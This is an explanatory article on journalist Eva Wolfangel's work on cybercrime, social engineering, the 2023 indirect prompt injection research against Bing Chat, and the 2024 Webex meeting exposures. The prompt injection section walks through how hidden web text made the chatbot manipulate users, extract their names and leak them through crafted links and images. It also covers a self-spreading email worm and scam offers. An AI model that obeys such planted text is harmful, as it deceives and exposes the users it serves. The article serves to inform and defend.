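# Eva Wolfangel's journalism on prompt injection and security weaknesses of AI systems

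## Up to 2022: a science journalist turns to hackers

Eva Wolfangel is a German freelance journalist who writes about artificial intelligence, virtual reality and IT security, mainly for the weekly DIE ZEIT and its website ZEIT ONLINE. Since 2023, Wolfangel has also covered the security of chatbots and other AI assistants, particularly prompt injection, in which text makes an application built on a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. Wolfangel came to this subject from reporting on criminal hackers and the people who chase them. Much of that reporting went into *Ein falscher Klick* ("One Wrong Click"), which Penguin published in 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

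### Career and awards

Wolfangel studied cultural studies, history and literature in Berlin and considers it an advantage not to have studied computer science. In CASW Showcase's *An Interview with Eva Wolfangel*, Wolfangel said that an outsider finds it easier to keep an independent view and ask what a technology will mean for people. In a first staff job, at a local daily in southern Germany, Wolfangel designed the weekly science pages alone. The pages won the German Aerospace Journalism Prize in 2008, and Wolfangel went freelance the same year. Wolfangel has since written for outlets including DIE ZEIT, Geo, Spiegel, the Swiss NZZ, the radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk and Technology Review. Swiss Cyber Storm's speaker biography, *Eva Wolfangel*, mentions a passion for trying out new technologies in person. That habit shaped the later chatbot stories, in which Wolfangel often types the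 messages to the chatbot.

In 2018 the Association of British Science Writers named Wolfangel European Science Journalist of the Year. One of the winning stories, published in DIE ZEIT in June 2017, was already on a topic close to security. CASW Showcase's *Awards* describes it as a story about a discreet company that identifies millions of online banking customers for their banks, without the customers' knowledge, by the traces they leave when they make a transfer. A privacy researcher gave Wolfangel the tip on the sidelines of a conference. She then had to persuade an editorial team that the company, an Israeli start-up with roots in the secret service, was worth a visit and not just a phone call.

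Wolfangel then joined the Knight Science Journalism Fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which gives mid-career journalists ten months of free study. The programme picked ten people from more than 120 applicants for 2019/20, according to MIT News' *Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT announces 2019-20 fellowship class*. In a profile by the Knight Science Journalism Program (2020), she explained that she asks how an innovation could go wrong so that society can decide what it wants from the technology, not to warn people off it. She won the German Reporterpreis in 2020 for a reportage about living in virtual worlds, according to Silbersalz Festival's *Eva Wolfangel*.

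### *Ein falscher Klick*

The book's introduction is titled "Es ist viel zu einfach" (It is far too easy), which is more or less the book's thesis. An attack on a company needs only one person to open the wrong attachment, and anyone with a day to spare can write an email that most people would open. Wolfangel also argues that criminal and state hacking overlap and feed each other, and that even well-meant state hacking against criminals weakens everybody's security. The book's four parts cover criminal hackers; state hackers; cyberwar that gets out of control and harms bystanders; and why people are so easy to attack and what really helps.

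Wolfangel travelled to Russia, Ukraine, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States to research the cases. The book presents them as reportage, mostly in the present tense, and alternates between criminals and the people who pursue them. In the first chapter, Wolfangel visits Sergey Pavlovich in Moscow in October 2021. Pavlovich had belonged to a ring that stole the data of more than 40 million credit cards, spent ten years in Belarusian prisons, and now runs a YouTube channel on which masked criminals explain their trade. Wolfangel pairs his story with that of Benoît Ancel, a French security researcher who learned his skills in computer forums as a teenager and now gives investigators tips about people like Pavlovich.

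The case between these two is about misreading an attacker. In 2014 hackers took the data of 83 million customers from the American bank JPMorgan Chase. They stole no money and worked very professionally, so the bank and the press suspected the Russian state, which had just come under sanctions for annexing Crimea. This suspicion delayed the investigation. In July 2015 the FBI arrested three men in Israel who had wanted investors' contact details for a stock fraud. Wolfangel concludes that defenders need to understand what attackers want, and that criminals can be as well organised as an intelligence service.

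Wolfangel relies on a survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, for how often attacks happen, which individual cases like these can't show. The survey put the yearly damage to German business at about 203 billion euros and found that 84 percent of companies reported attacks. It's best to treat the damage figure as a rough order of magnitude. Sven Herpig, a cybersecurity policy researcher, said in the podcast episode *Cybersicherheit* (2023) from Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte that nobody really has an overview, because most German companies have no duty to report attacks.

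One reason for the silence is shame, as Wolfangel found with Hellmann, a logistics company in Osnabrück with almost 11,000 employees. Hackers broke into its systems shortly before Christmas 2021. The company noticed them before they could encrypt anything and paid no ransom, but it could hardly work for several days. Some weeks later, gigabytes of its internal data appeared on the darknet. Wolfangel learned of the attack through that leak and had to persuade the company to receive a reporter.

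### How social engineering works

Security specialists call it social engineering when someone gets access or information by persuading or deceiving people instead of breaking technology. The book opens with an example in which Wolfangel plays the attacker. Eric Rosenbach, who had been responsible for the Pentagon's cyber strategy under Barack Obama, was teaching a seminar on cyber conflict at Harvard in 2019, and Wolfangel attended it during the fellowship. One piece of homework was to send Rosenbach a spear-phishing email, a fraudulent message made to measure for a single person. Such an attack goes roughly like this:

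1. The attacker collects facts about the target. Wolfangel spent one night researching Rosenbach and was astonished at how much private information turned up.
2. Out of these facts the attacker makes a pretext, a reason for writing that fits the target's life so well that the message raises no questions.
3. The attacker forges the sender's address. Wolfangel calls this an easy exercise.
4. The attacker attaches malicious software, which is for sale on the internet and takes little research to find.
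5. The target opens the attachment. The software then spies on the computer, encrypts the files, or does both.

Wolfangel's email was an exercise that Rosenbach had set, and it infected nothing. He gave it an A, the top grade, and explained that he had found it trustworthy and would have caught a virus in a real attack. The first sentence of the book, in which Wolfangel claims to have hacked Obama's security adviser, therefore somewhat overstates what happened. Still, Rosenbach knew better than almost anyone what such emails look like, so the grade is decent evidence that expertise alone does not protect against a well-researched message. One seminar can't show how often a real attack would succeed.

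The same method works in live conversation. While Wolfangel was finishing the book, a man called who claimed to be from Europol, with the FBI listening in. Police had found a car rented in Wolfangel's name on the edge of Berlin, he said, dented and full of blood, and somebody was laundering money through Wolfangel's accounts. Then he changed his tone and said he believed in Wolfangel's innocence and wanted to help. He asked Wolfangel to open a laptop and search for TeamViewer, a program that lets one person control another's computer remotely. Wolfangel recognised the trick and invented technical excuses to see what the caller would try next. He had an answer to each one, and handed over to several "officers" who gave full names and service numbers and took turns being kind and stern. A young woman Wolfangel met during the research had lost a five-figure sum to criminals of this kind.

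The book's main advice for ordinary users is to learn these patterns, because people who know them can avoid many of the dangers, and to talk about attacks instead of treating them as a disgrace. In the podcast of Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte, Wolfangel later reduced the practical advice to three measures: turning on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password; installing updates at once; and stopping to think before opening an attachment or typing login details into a website. Wolfangel trusts the third measure least, because good deceptions are designed to switch off critical thought. Wolfangel's guide for the Knight Science Journalism Program (2025) adds a habit that would have helped against the Rosenbach email, which is to check with the sender through another channel, such as Signal, when in doubt, even if the address matches exactly.

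### Worms, gangs and the police

Wolfangel wrote about the criminals again in May 2023, in the essay "Hase und Igel im Darknet" (Hare and Hedgehog in the Darknet). It opens *Cybersicherheit* (2023) by Wolfangel, Schabhüser and colleagues, an issue of the journal Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte. The title compares the police to the hare in a German folk tale, which runs itself to death because a hedgehog is always at the finish already.

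The early computer viruses were mostly games or attempts at self-help. Two brothers wrote "Brain" in 1986 to protect their medical software against illegal copying, and put their address in the code so they could help people whose computers it infected. Malware became profitable with the World Wide Web. The central figure in Wolfangel's account is Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian who built Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, and licensed it for more than 10,000 dollars a copy. Zeus could also make a computer part of a botnet, a network of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely.

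At first the police could stop a botnet by seizing the central server that sent the orders. This didn't work against Storm Worm, which spread in January 2007, because its infected machines passed orders to one another and the network kept running when one was shut down. Conficker followed at the end of 2008, infected up to 15 million computers and paralysed the university hospital in Düsseldorf, among other places. Nobody knows for certain who was behind either of them. Bogachev then used the same decentralised design for a new botnet, Gameover Zeus, and in November 2012 the FBI watched it steal 6.9 million dollars in a single transfer. At the end of May 2014 the German researcher Tillmann Werner and a colleague fought Bogachev for control of the network for two days and nights from an FBI office in Pittsburgh, until he gave up. In Wolfangel's account, Bogachev is still free, and there is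 a three-million-dollar bounty on him.

His business model continued after the botnet ended. Today's gangs mostly use ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files, and demand money to unlock them. Separate specialists handle the first break-in, the attack code, the sale of stolen data and the money laundering. Those who handle the break-in include experts in social engineering. The gang Hive had about 1,500 victims worldwide, more than 70 of them in Germany, and extorted over 100 million euros. Daniel Lorch, a detective in the Swabian town of Esslingen, told Wolfangel that Hive had also hit hospitals in Brazil and that patients had died. The essay gives no other source for the deaths.

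Lorch's team was working on the case of a single local victim when it found a way into Hive's systems. Together with the FBI and other agencies, the investigators moved from server to server, mapped the network and read the gang's messages for half a year. They could see whom Hive planned to attack next. They also watched one attacker repeatedly fail to get past a company's defenses, get annoyed and give up, which Lorch takes as proof that every protective measure helps. In early 2023 the agencies took down hundreds of Hive's darknet sites and seized much of its equipment, including 15 servers in the United States and the Netherlands.

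Wolfangel presents this as a possible turning point, mainly because the investigators are confident that they can win. The October 2023 podcast is more sober. In it, Wolfangel points out that the police had captured the infrastructure but not the people, that many companies keep paying, and that countless other criminals run the same business. That seems the better reading of the case, since the operation hurt one gang badly but left the market as it was.

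### Terms for what follows

A vulnerability is a fault in a system that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Wolfangel writes in the essay on worms and gangs that in the early 2000s, a person who discovered one in Windows had nobody at Microsoft to report it to. The usual procedure now is responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the system's owner and allows time for a repair before publishing. The order matters because publication also informs attackers. When a company releases a repair, the accompanying notes typically explain the fault, and criminals look for machines without the update. According to the guide for the Knight Science Journalism Program, Wolfangel knows of a major institution that fell victim to ransomware because it was a few minutes too slow.

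In Germany, many such reports come from the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest association of hackers, founded in 1981. "Hacker" here means someone who takes technology apart to understand it, not necessarily a criminal. The club's members look for weaknesses in the technology of companies and public bodies, make them public, and argue for privacy and free access to information. The club became famous in 1984, when members exploited the post office's online service to move about 135,000 marks from a Hamburg savings bank to the club, then gave the money back.

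A large language model is a program that continues or answers text, and it is the core of a chatbot. Its developers train it by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in huge amounts of text. A prompt is the text that the model responds to. Most chatbots also have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally don't see. An airline might use it to instruct the chatbot to answer only questions about bookings and to keep these instructions secret.

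A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one continuous sequence of text. Markers separate the two, and developers train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency that the user's wording can override. By contrast, when an ordinary program compares a password with the stored one, the wording of the user's request doesn't change the result.

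### Language and trust

In the introduction to the book, Wolfangel writes that criminal and state hackers exploit people's trust, and calls this one of the trends in the field. According to the podcast, criminals send so many phishing emails that one will eventually reach someone who happens to be expecting such a message, and time pressure makes that person more likely to click. This is why Wolfangel objects when companies blame their staff for clicking. In her view, awareness training is no excuse for neglecting technical protection, which means filtering out emails with a false sender and building systems so that a criminal who takes over one account can't do much with it.

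Wolfangel was speaking of people, but it takes only a small inference to apply the advice to chatbots. A chatbot also acts on what it reads, and from 2023 onwards attackers could mislead it with well-chosen text alone, typed into the chat or hidden in a web page. Companies would then also have to assume that somebody will fool the chatbot sooner or later, and limit the damage that can follow.

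## 2023: hidden text takes over AI assistants

In February 2023 Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI, to its first users. It could search the web before answering, and in Microsoft's browser Edge it could also read the page the user had open. In the same month, a group from Saarbrücken published the first version of *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023). The paper showed that an attacker can take over an assistant without typing anything to it, by leaving text where the assistant will read it. The group named this indirect prompt injection.

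### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection had been known for less than a year. The company Preamble had reported it to OpenAI in May 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison named it later that year. In the early cases the attacker was the user. The Stanford student Kevin Liu, for example, got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt and its internal codename, Sydney, according to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing's AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*. A user who does this tampers with their own conversation and mostly harms the operator, by exposing a secret or breaking a rule.

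With indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The application fetches the page and adds its text to the sequence that already holds the system prompt and the user's request. No component separates the instructions in this sequence from the material to be processed, so a sentence on the page that reads like an instruction can have the same effect as one from the user. Christoph Endres, a co-author of the paper, wrote in his slides for a May 2024 lecture, *Gezieltes Kompromittiern von Sprachmodellen* (Endres, 2024), that language models distinguish neither between instructions and information nor between safe and unsafe sources.

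Older software had a similar problem, and programmers found a way to deal with it. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets program code into somebody else's website, for example through a comment field, and other visitors' browsers run it. *Hype(r) Hype(r) Wenn Eingabe und Code eins werden* (2026), a set of slides from the German security firm RedTeam Pentesting, classes this as known and solved, then raises the question of whether the content of a web page can influence a chatbot's prompt. Browsers follow a fixed grammar, so a website can convert the few characters that begin a command, and the browser will show the comment as plain text. Ordinary language has no such characters. "Send me the report" may be a request in one email and a quotation in the next, and only the context shows which.

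At the start of March 2023, OpenAI published a format that marks each piece of text with its source. Its developers wrote that this offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections, Vice reported. The Saarbrücken group used OpenAI's chat format in its GPT-4 test applications, but the hidden instructions still worked.

The paper also has direct evidence that companies had been screening the wrong input. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, wording that gets a model to produce content its maker wanted it to refuse. When similar text came from a web page, the model followed it. Microsoft seems to have filtered users' messages and the chatbot's answers, but not the web pages the chatbot read.

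### One week in February

Kai Greshake was a student at Saarland University and worked for sequire technology, an IT security company in Saarbrücken. In mid-February 2023, he and Endres, also of sequire, suspected that applications built on language models had this weakness and looked for somebody to check the idea. Endres recalls that it took only a few hours to find Sahar Abdelnabi, Thorsten Holz and Mario Fritz at CISPA, a research centre for information security in the same region. In *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered through successful cooperation*, by CISPA's Koltermann (2023), Abdelnabi recalls that the group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week because the topic was so prominent at the time.

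Because of this haste, people who cite the paper can be referring to different evidence. The abstract of the first version describes only demonstrations "within synthetic applications", meaning mock-ups. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier reprinted that abstract on his blog on 7 March and added no tests of his own (Schneier (2023), *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*). Endres says that all the scenarios were speculative at that point. The researchers got access to Bing Chat only after the first version was out. Their demonstration was public by 1 March, when Willison (2023), in *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, linked to it and called it "a really clever attack". The much longer version of May 2023 contains the tests on the real product.

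The mock-up was a chat application that ran on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. The researchers gave it tools for searching, reading the open web page, fetching URLs, reading and sending email, looking up contacts in an address book and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. To test Bing Chat without exposing anyone else to the attack, the researchers put their instructions in invisible comments in web pages stored on their own computers, then opened those pages in Edge with the chatbot in the sidebar.

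In February, the researchers did not know whether the attack would work as well on models trained with human feedback, a method meant to make a model behave as people want. The May version also showed that GPT-4, which had gone through such training, followed the hidden text.

### Ways in and kinds of harm

Greshake and colleagues describe four methods of delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker puts the text on a website, in a social media post or in a public code library and waits for an assistant to retrieve it. Search engine optimisation, which makes a page rank higher in search results, can speed this up. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text to the victim, typically in an email that an assistant will process. In user-driven delivery, the victim enters the text themselves, for instance by copying a passage from the attacker's website and pasting it into ChatGPT without noticing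 the extra lines. The fourth method, hidden injection, disguises the text and can be combined with any of the others. A short, inconspicuous instruction can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or the attacker can encode the text so that a person or a filter doesn't recognise it. The researchers tested the two-step version on a mock-up, using a copy of Wikipedia's Albert Einstein page. They tested encoding on Bing Chat and were surprised that it decoded the text and obeyed without being told what to do with it.

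The paper sorts the harm into six classes. The table gives examples from each, and where the researchers tried them.

| Class of harm | What the researchers got the model to do | Test system |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Coax the user's real name out of the conversation and pass it to the attacker | Mock-up and Bing Chat |
| Fraud | Tell the user about a free gift card that requires "verifying" an account | Bing Chat |
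| Malware | Recommend a malicious link | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Forward the hidden text by email to people in the address book | Mock-up |
| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker's server, or save the hidden text in memory so that it returns in a later session | Mock-up |
| Intrusion | Distort the suggestions of a programming assistant | GitHub Copilot |
| Manipulated content | Summarise search results wrongly, leave out The New York Times, deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
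| Availability | Keep itself busy until it times out, or spoil its own search queries | Bing Chat |

The most alarming entries come from the mock-ups. In one, an email makes each assistant forward it to the next. This is a computer worm written in ordinary language, and it recalls Storm Worm and Conficker from Wolfangel's history of malware. But the group showed it only in an application it had built itself, with prepared emails. The group had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product for which such a worm would have mattered. It did test GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, which was a fairly poor target because the injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect in larger programs.

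The real Bing Chat misled people with surprisingly little direction, so an attacker could leave much of the persuasion to the model. The text for the gift card did not explain how to convince anyone, yet the chatbot urged the user to hurry because the offer was valid only for a limited time. In another test, it presented the attacker's link as an urgent security update for Edge. After the researchers told it to avoid The New York Times, it searched for evidence against the newspaper and cited an article that did not support its claim.

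### A conversation about the weather

The attack on the user's name shows how the parts work together. The following sequence combines the paper's test session with demonstrations the researchers published online and presented in talks.

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page in a form that people can't see. On Greshake's demonstration page they were ordinary text in font size zero.
2. A user who has allowed Bing Chat to read open pages visits this one in Edge and starts a conversation in the sidebar. Greshake told Vice that Bing inserted some of the page's content at that moment. The hidden text is now part of the prompt.
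3. The user asks about something unrelated. In the test session it was tomorrow's weather, and the chatbot answered the question.
4. The chatbot then turns to small talk. It asked whether the user had plans and what kind of work they did. When the researcher playing the user claimed to be a journalist, it wanted to know whether they wrote under their real name.
5. Once it has the name, the chatbot builds a web address that contains it and offers this as a link. In the session it promised access to an exclusive online community and included a personal "code", which was the invented name John Smith written almost backwards.
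6. The user clicks, and the browser requests the address from the attacker's server. If the name is part of the requested address, the server can record it.

The link in step 5 can look harmless because a chatbot can hide the address behind a few friendly words. *Compromising LLMs*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Greshake, 2023), gives the example of a user planning a trip to Paris. The address starts with the attacker's domain, continues with the user's name and ends in what looks like a website about Parisian landmarks. The attacker doesn't have to break into the computer or install anything, because opening the link sends the whole address, including the name, to the attacker's server.

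The same talk describes a variant that works without the click. If the chatbot's answer includes an image, the chat window automatically loads it from its address. An attacker can have the chatbot write the secret into the address of an empty image, so the chat window sends the secret out as soon as the answer appears.

If the user refuses to give a name, the chatbot may ask again later, because the hidden text stays in the prompt for the rest of the conversation. The paper suggests that a state could use this to identify journalists or whistleblowers by placing the text on pages they are likely to visit.

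The paper gives no success rates for the attack, which the researchers say are hard to measure in open conversations. They report instead that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They did not test whether real users would fall for the chatbot's questions, and they concede that it sometimes asked blatantly. The tests therefore show that the chatbot would follow the hidden text, but not how many people would lose their data.

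The claim that the attack works outside the researchers' own files has some independent support. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, added a line of white text to his public biography page asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. Bing later generated a biography that said he had received several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes the incident.

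### Microsoft's response

The researchers informed OpenAI and Microsoft, as responsible disclosure requires, and later Google. In their paper, they call it a grey area whether they had found a new vulnerability, since it was common knowledge that prompts can steer a language model.

Microsoft told Vice that it was taking "appropriate action" and that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge. It also stopped Bing Chat from reading sites on GitHub Pages, the service that hosted the demonstration. This disabled the demonstration, but an attacker could still use any other website. By April the company sounded less confident. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led its work on AI security, told MIT Technology Review that there was "no silver bullet at this point", and did not say whether his team had found the problem before the launch.

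Microsoft made one deeper repair after Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported on 8 April 2023 a way to get data out of Bing Chat. On 15 June, Microsoft told him that it had implemented a fix, and his attack no longer worked. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* that, as far as he could tell, the main change was a rule that let the browser load images from only a few trusted addresses. The rule blocks one way of sending data out, but the chatbot can still follow instructions in hidden text. Limiting the damage is ordinary security practice, and in 2023 it was more promising than trying to make the model immune to such instructions.

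Greshake and colleagues explain why it is difficult to make an assistant immune. A company could have a second model remove instructions from everything the assistant reads. But the same text may also take control of a second model that is as capable as the first, and a simpler model may miss an instruction that the attacker has encoded. Koltermann reported in August that the vendors had not been able to fix the weakness fully. It affected Google as well as Microsoft. Endres also describes a September 2023 attack on Google's chatbot Bard, in which a manipulated document shared with a user made Bard send out data from the user's Google files.

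The German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued a warning in July. The full English title of BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) includes the words "Intrinsic Vulnerability", so the agency treated the weakness as part of the technology rather than one company's mistake. Koltermann quotes its advice to assess this risk explicitly before building a language model into an application, and to have a human authorise any potentially critical action.

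### In the press

Vice and MIT Technology Review introduced the research to a wider public. Vice concentrated on the Bing demonstration, interviewed Greshake, and explained that the tests began on mock-ups and that users had to switch on the page-reading feature. However, Vice wrongly described the system prompt as something Bing Chat had learned during training, when it is text the operator supplies.

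MIT Technology Review's article of 3 April is broader and more pessimistic. It covers hidden text as one of three problems, along with jailbreaks and the poisoning of training data, and quotes researchers who did not work on the paper. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich expected "pretty much a disaster" for security and privacy. The article describes a demonstration in which Bing Chat posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. It overstates how easily the attack works by saying that the user only had to visit the website. According to the researchers' own page, the user must also have given Bing Chat permission to read the site and must interact with Bing Chat while the site is open.

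The accessible record contains no 2023 article by Wolfangel on the paper, only talks from 2024 on the same weakness. In the May 2024 slides *Mein Freund der Bot?*, Wolfangel tells journalists that AI listens to language and that "we" can use this against it. According to the description of *When Chatbots Talk Too Much*, Wolfangel's talk at the Swiss Cyber Storm conference, social engineering works on chatbots. A summary below the description mentions phishing and data theft through Bing Chat, but the talk is mainly about Wolfangel's own attempts to manipulate chatbots.

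The comparison with social engineering helps lay readers understand why an attacker needs no programming skills, a point that MIT Technology Review also makes, and it connects the new weakness to the fraudulent emails and phone calls in *Ein falscher Klick*. But it is a simplification, because someone who gets a strange email can at least ask who sent it, whereas a language model has no reliable way of telling the user's words from a stranger's. The phrase "we can manipulate chatbots" also suggests that the attacker is typing into a chat window, but in the Bing demonstration the person typing was the target. The attacker's text got the chatbot to manipulate that person through small talk about the weather.

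## 2024: open Webex meetings and work with hackers

In May and June 2024, Wolfangel reported that anyone with the link to one Webex meeting of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, could guess the links to thousands of others. Webex is video-conferencing software from the American company Cisco, and German ministries, authorities and parties use it too. The weakness had nothing to do with language models, but it is a useful comparison for prompt injection because programmers have long understood this kind of fault and know how to remove it. People argued instead about how much it had exposed and who should have warned whom.

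### The Bundeswehr's meetings

ZEIT ONLINE published the first report on Saturday, 4 May. Two months earlier, the head of the Russian state-backed channel RT had posted a recording of four senior air force officers discussing the Taurus cruise missile over Webex. According to heise online's *Bundeswehr Webex conferences were accessible for months*, Defence Minister Boris Pistorius then stressed that the troops used a "Webex for Bundeswehr" on their own systems. The fault reported in May was in that installation. The ministry later found no direct connection between the two cases.

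According to AFP's *German army faces new questions over online security* (2024), ZEIT ONLINE had found more than 6,000 meetings. They went back to early November 2023, and one on 25 April had the subject "Review Taurus milestone plan and finalization". Some were classified "for official use only", the lowest German level of secrecy and the highest that the rules allow to be discussed on Webex. The Bundeswehr says it holds around 1,500 Webex meetings a day, so the 6,000 are probably a small share of those it held in that half-year.

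The journalists also found personal meeting rooms, which the software creates for every registered user at a permanent address. According to AFP, 248,000 Bundeswehr members had such a room. One of them was Ingo Gerhartz, the head of the air force and one of the four officers on the Russian recording. Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the ministers Robert Habeck and Christian Lindner had rooms with the same weakness, and ZEIT ONLINE could still connect to Scholz's on the day the article appeared.

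ZEIT ONLINE said it had entered Gerhartz's room. A Bundeswehr spokesman told AFP that nobody could have taken part in a conference without authorisation or without the participants noticing. Both statements can be true, because anybody could reach the waiting room but the owner then had to let them in, according to a spokesperson for the Bundeswehr's cyber command in heise online's *Bundeswehr suspends use of Webex for external communication*. The spokesperson also confirmed that outsiders could see the names of invitees, the topics and the times. SecurityWeek's *Cisco Patches Webex Bugs Following Exposure of German Government Meetings* (2024) therefore goes too far in suggesting that the rooms were easy to enter and might have exposed classified information. There is no evidence that anybody overheard a Bundeswehr conversation through this fault.

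The cyber command learned of the problem on 29 April, when ZEIT ONLINE asked for comment, and the Bundeswehr says it closed the gap within 24 hours. After publication, it suspended Webex for communication with outsiders until it had finished its analysis and added safeguards. Internal meetings continued on the ministry's own network.

The names, topics and times of meetings are valuable to attackers even without the conversations. Netzbegrünung, the association that first noticed the fault, pointed out that room names in the form "first name.surname" could reveal an almost complete list of the Bundeswehr's email addresses. heise online expected more spear phishing as a result. A list of who is meeting whom about what would give attackers believable pretexts for thousands of emails, whereas Wolfangel had needed a night of research to find one for the exercise in *Ein falscher Klick*.

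### Guessing a link

Each meeting had a number, which was part of its link. BornCity's *Webex* summarises Netzbegrünung's explanation that the system gave out the numbers in ascending order, so a person who knew a fairly recent one could guess others. Security specialists use the term enumeration for trying numbers or names in sequence to find hidden items. If the guess was right, the page displayed the meeting's title, organiser, time and telephone dial-in details, unless the organiser had set it otherwise.

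To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose a server holds 6,000 meetings and someone has an invitation to number 700,100. If the numbers run in sequence, that person can find the next meeting by changing the last digit. If the server assigns numbers at random, the average number of tries needed to find a meeting is roughly the number of possible meeting numbers divided by the number of meetings.

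| How the server numbers its 6,000 meetings | Average tries to find one more | Time at ten tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 1 | A tenth of a second |
| At random, nine digits | About 170,000 | Under five hours |
| At random, eleven digits | About 17 million | 19 days |
| At random, 122 binary digits (a standard random identifier) | About 9 × 10³² | About 3 × 10²⁴ years |

Going through the whole list takes about 6,000 tries, or ten minutes, when the meeting numbers are sequential. Random numbers require a new search for every meeting, because finding one doesn't help to find the next.

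According to Techzine, Cisco maintained after the first report that nobody could guess links in the cloud version, which it runs in its own data centres, because that version was supposed to use random numbers of nine to eleven digits. Even if that had been true, numbers of this length would have given only modest protection unless the server also blocked visitors who kept guessing.

A long random number makes a meeting hard to find, but the more thorough fix is for the server to check whether the person requesting an entry is allowed to see it. SecurityWeek describes the Bundeswehr's flaw as an apparent "insecure direct object reference", meaning that a program fetches whatever entry the number in a link points to without making this check. Programmers can add the check as a fixed rule, but they cannot do the same for the text that a chatbot reads.

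### Inside the conversation

In the week after the first report, Wolfangel attended several internal meetings of the Social Democratic Party (SPD), the chancellor's party, which also used Webex. She had no invitation, and some of her visits went unnoticed. The party confirmed the incident in heise online's *SPD*. It had learned of the security gap from Wolfangel and then switched off its entire conference system. It would not say whether anyone else had got in or whether confidential information had leaked.

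According to Techzine, nobody noticed Wolfangel because she had joined by telephone, so no new face appeared on the screen. Techzine also reports that even when a meeting had a password, callers who didn't know it could sometimes get in by pressing the hash key. This helps explain an apparent contradiction with Cisco's account. Cisco told Pfister (2024, *No need to panic*) that scheduled meetings require a password by default and that customers who change this do so against its advice. But Cisco later advised customers to verify that people who dial in by phone need a passcode, so a meeting could evidently require a password on the web but not by phone.

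At the start of June, ZEIT ONLINE published the wider finding, which concerned the cloud version that Cisco had described as unaffected, under the title "Mithören, wenn Beamte sprechen" (Listening in when officials talk). heise online's *WebEx* reports hundreds of thousands of affected meetings held by authorities and companies in Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Austria, France, Switzerland, Ireland and Denmark. The Dutch government was especially affected. According to the newspaper de Volkskrant, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vulnerability in Cisco Webex cloud service exposed government authorities, companies* (2024), the German hackers had collected information on more than ten thousand of its meetings.

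Wolfangel dialled into two of the calls, a daily meeting at the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees and one at the health insurer Barmer. Techzine names the SPD instead of the migration office. heise online and BornCity name the office, so Techzine probably merged the May and June reports.

According to *Webex by Cisco* (2024), by the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), outsiders could see a cloud meeting's number and title, the host's name, the date and time, and the planned duration, but not passwords or information about participants. The Bundeswehr's installation had also revealed the invitees. The cloud fault was worse in another respect, because it gave outsiders access to the conversation itself when a meeting had no password.

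Techzine plays this down, arguing that two successful entries among hundreds of thousands of meetings are rare exceptions that don't cast doubt on Webex as a whole. That would be a good argument if Wolfangel had tried to enter a large share of those meetings, but Techzine doesn't say how many she tried. A reporter who wants to prove that outsiders can get into meetings also has little reason to enter hundreds of them.

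### What Cisco and the authorities said

Cisco says it identified the bugs in early May 2024 and had repaired them worldwide by 28 May. Its public notice changed within a week. The 4 June version, as quoted by SecurityWeek, mentioned customers in the Frankfurt data centre. The 5 June version no longer mentioned Frankfurt, and Cisco wrote that it had seen no further attempts to obtain meeting data since the repair. In the 11 June version, Cisco wrote only that it had seen no further "successful" attempts. It added that it has no access logs from before 6 May, that the same researchers had very probably taken a larger set of data before then, and that customers had reported successful dial-ins by phone. In such a call, Cisco says, the person identified themselves and said they were supporting security research.

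Cisco's logs from before 6 May are missing, so it is unclear whether spies used the gap before then. BSI knew of nobody besides the researchers who had used it, and the Interior Ministry said there was no sign of such use as far back as the logs went. BornCity states that nobody else had exploited the gap, which is more than the evidence supports.

The federal authorities assessed the problem differently. The Interior Ministry still called it an "alleged security vulnerability" after Cisco had confirmed it, and said that faults in individual products do not allow a general judgment of their security. BSI, which the ministry oversees and which was itself affected, treated the vulnerability as real and reported the leak to the federal data protection commissioner. Cisco said it had notified the affected customers, but BSI found that some potentially affected customers had not been notified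 and that the others had received incomplete information.

BSI published its warning on 10 June, several days after the article. The fix protected new meetings, but outsiders might still find those created before 28 May, so the agency advised organisers to delete and recreate them, especially recurring ones. It also recommended setting a password for every meeting, using a waiting room and, where possible, checking who is joining. BSI wrote that customers who had followed its advice lost "only" metadata (its quotation marks), and in the same document it called communication tools exceptionally interesting targets.

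Politicians asked why the authorities had trusted Webex. Cisco had advertised since 2019 that the service met C5, a BSI catalogue of security criteria for cloud services. BSI's vice president Gerhard Schabhüser replied in a letter, quoted in heise online's *WebEx* (2024), that his agency had never recommended Webex. Under C5, the provider hires the auditors and BSI makes no assessment of its own. The Green members of parliament Misbah Khan and Konstantin von Notz called for a general review of the state's communication systems and found it inexplicable that nobody had begun one in early May.

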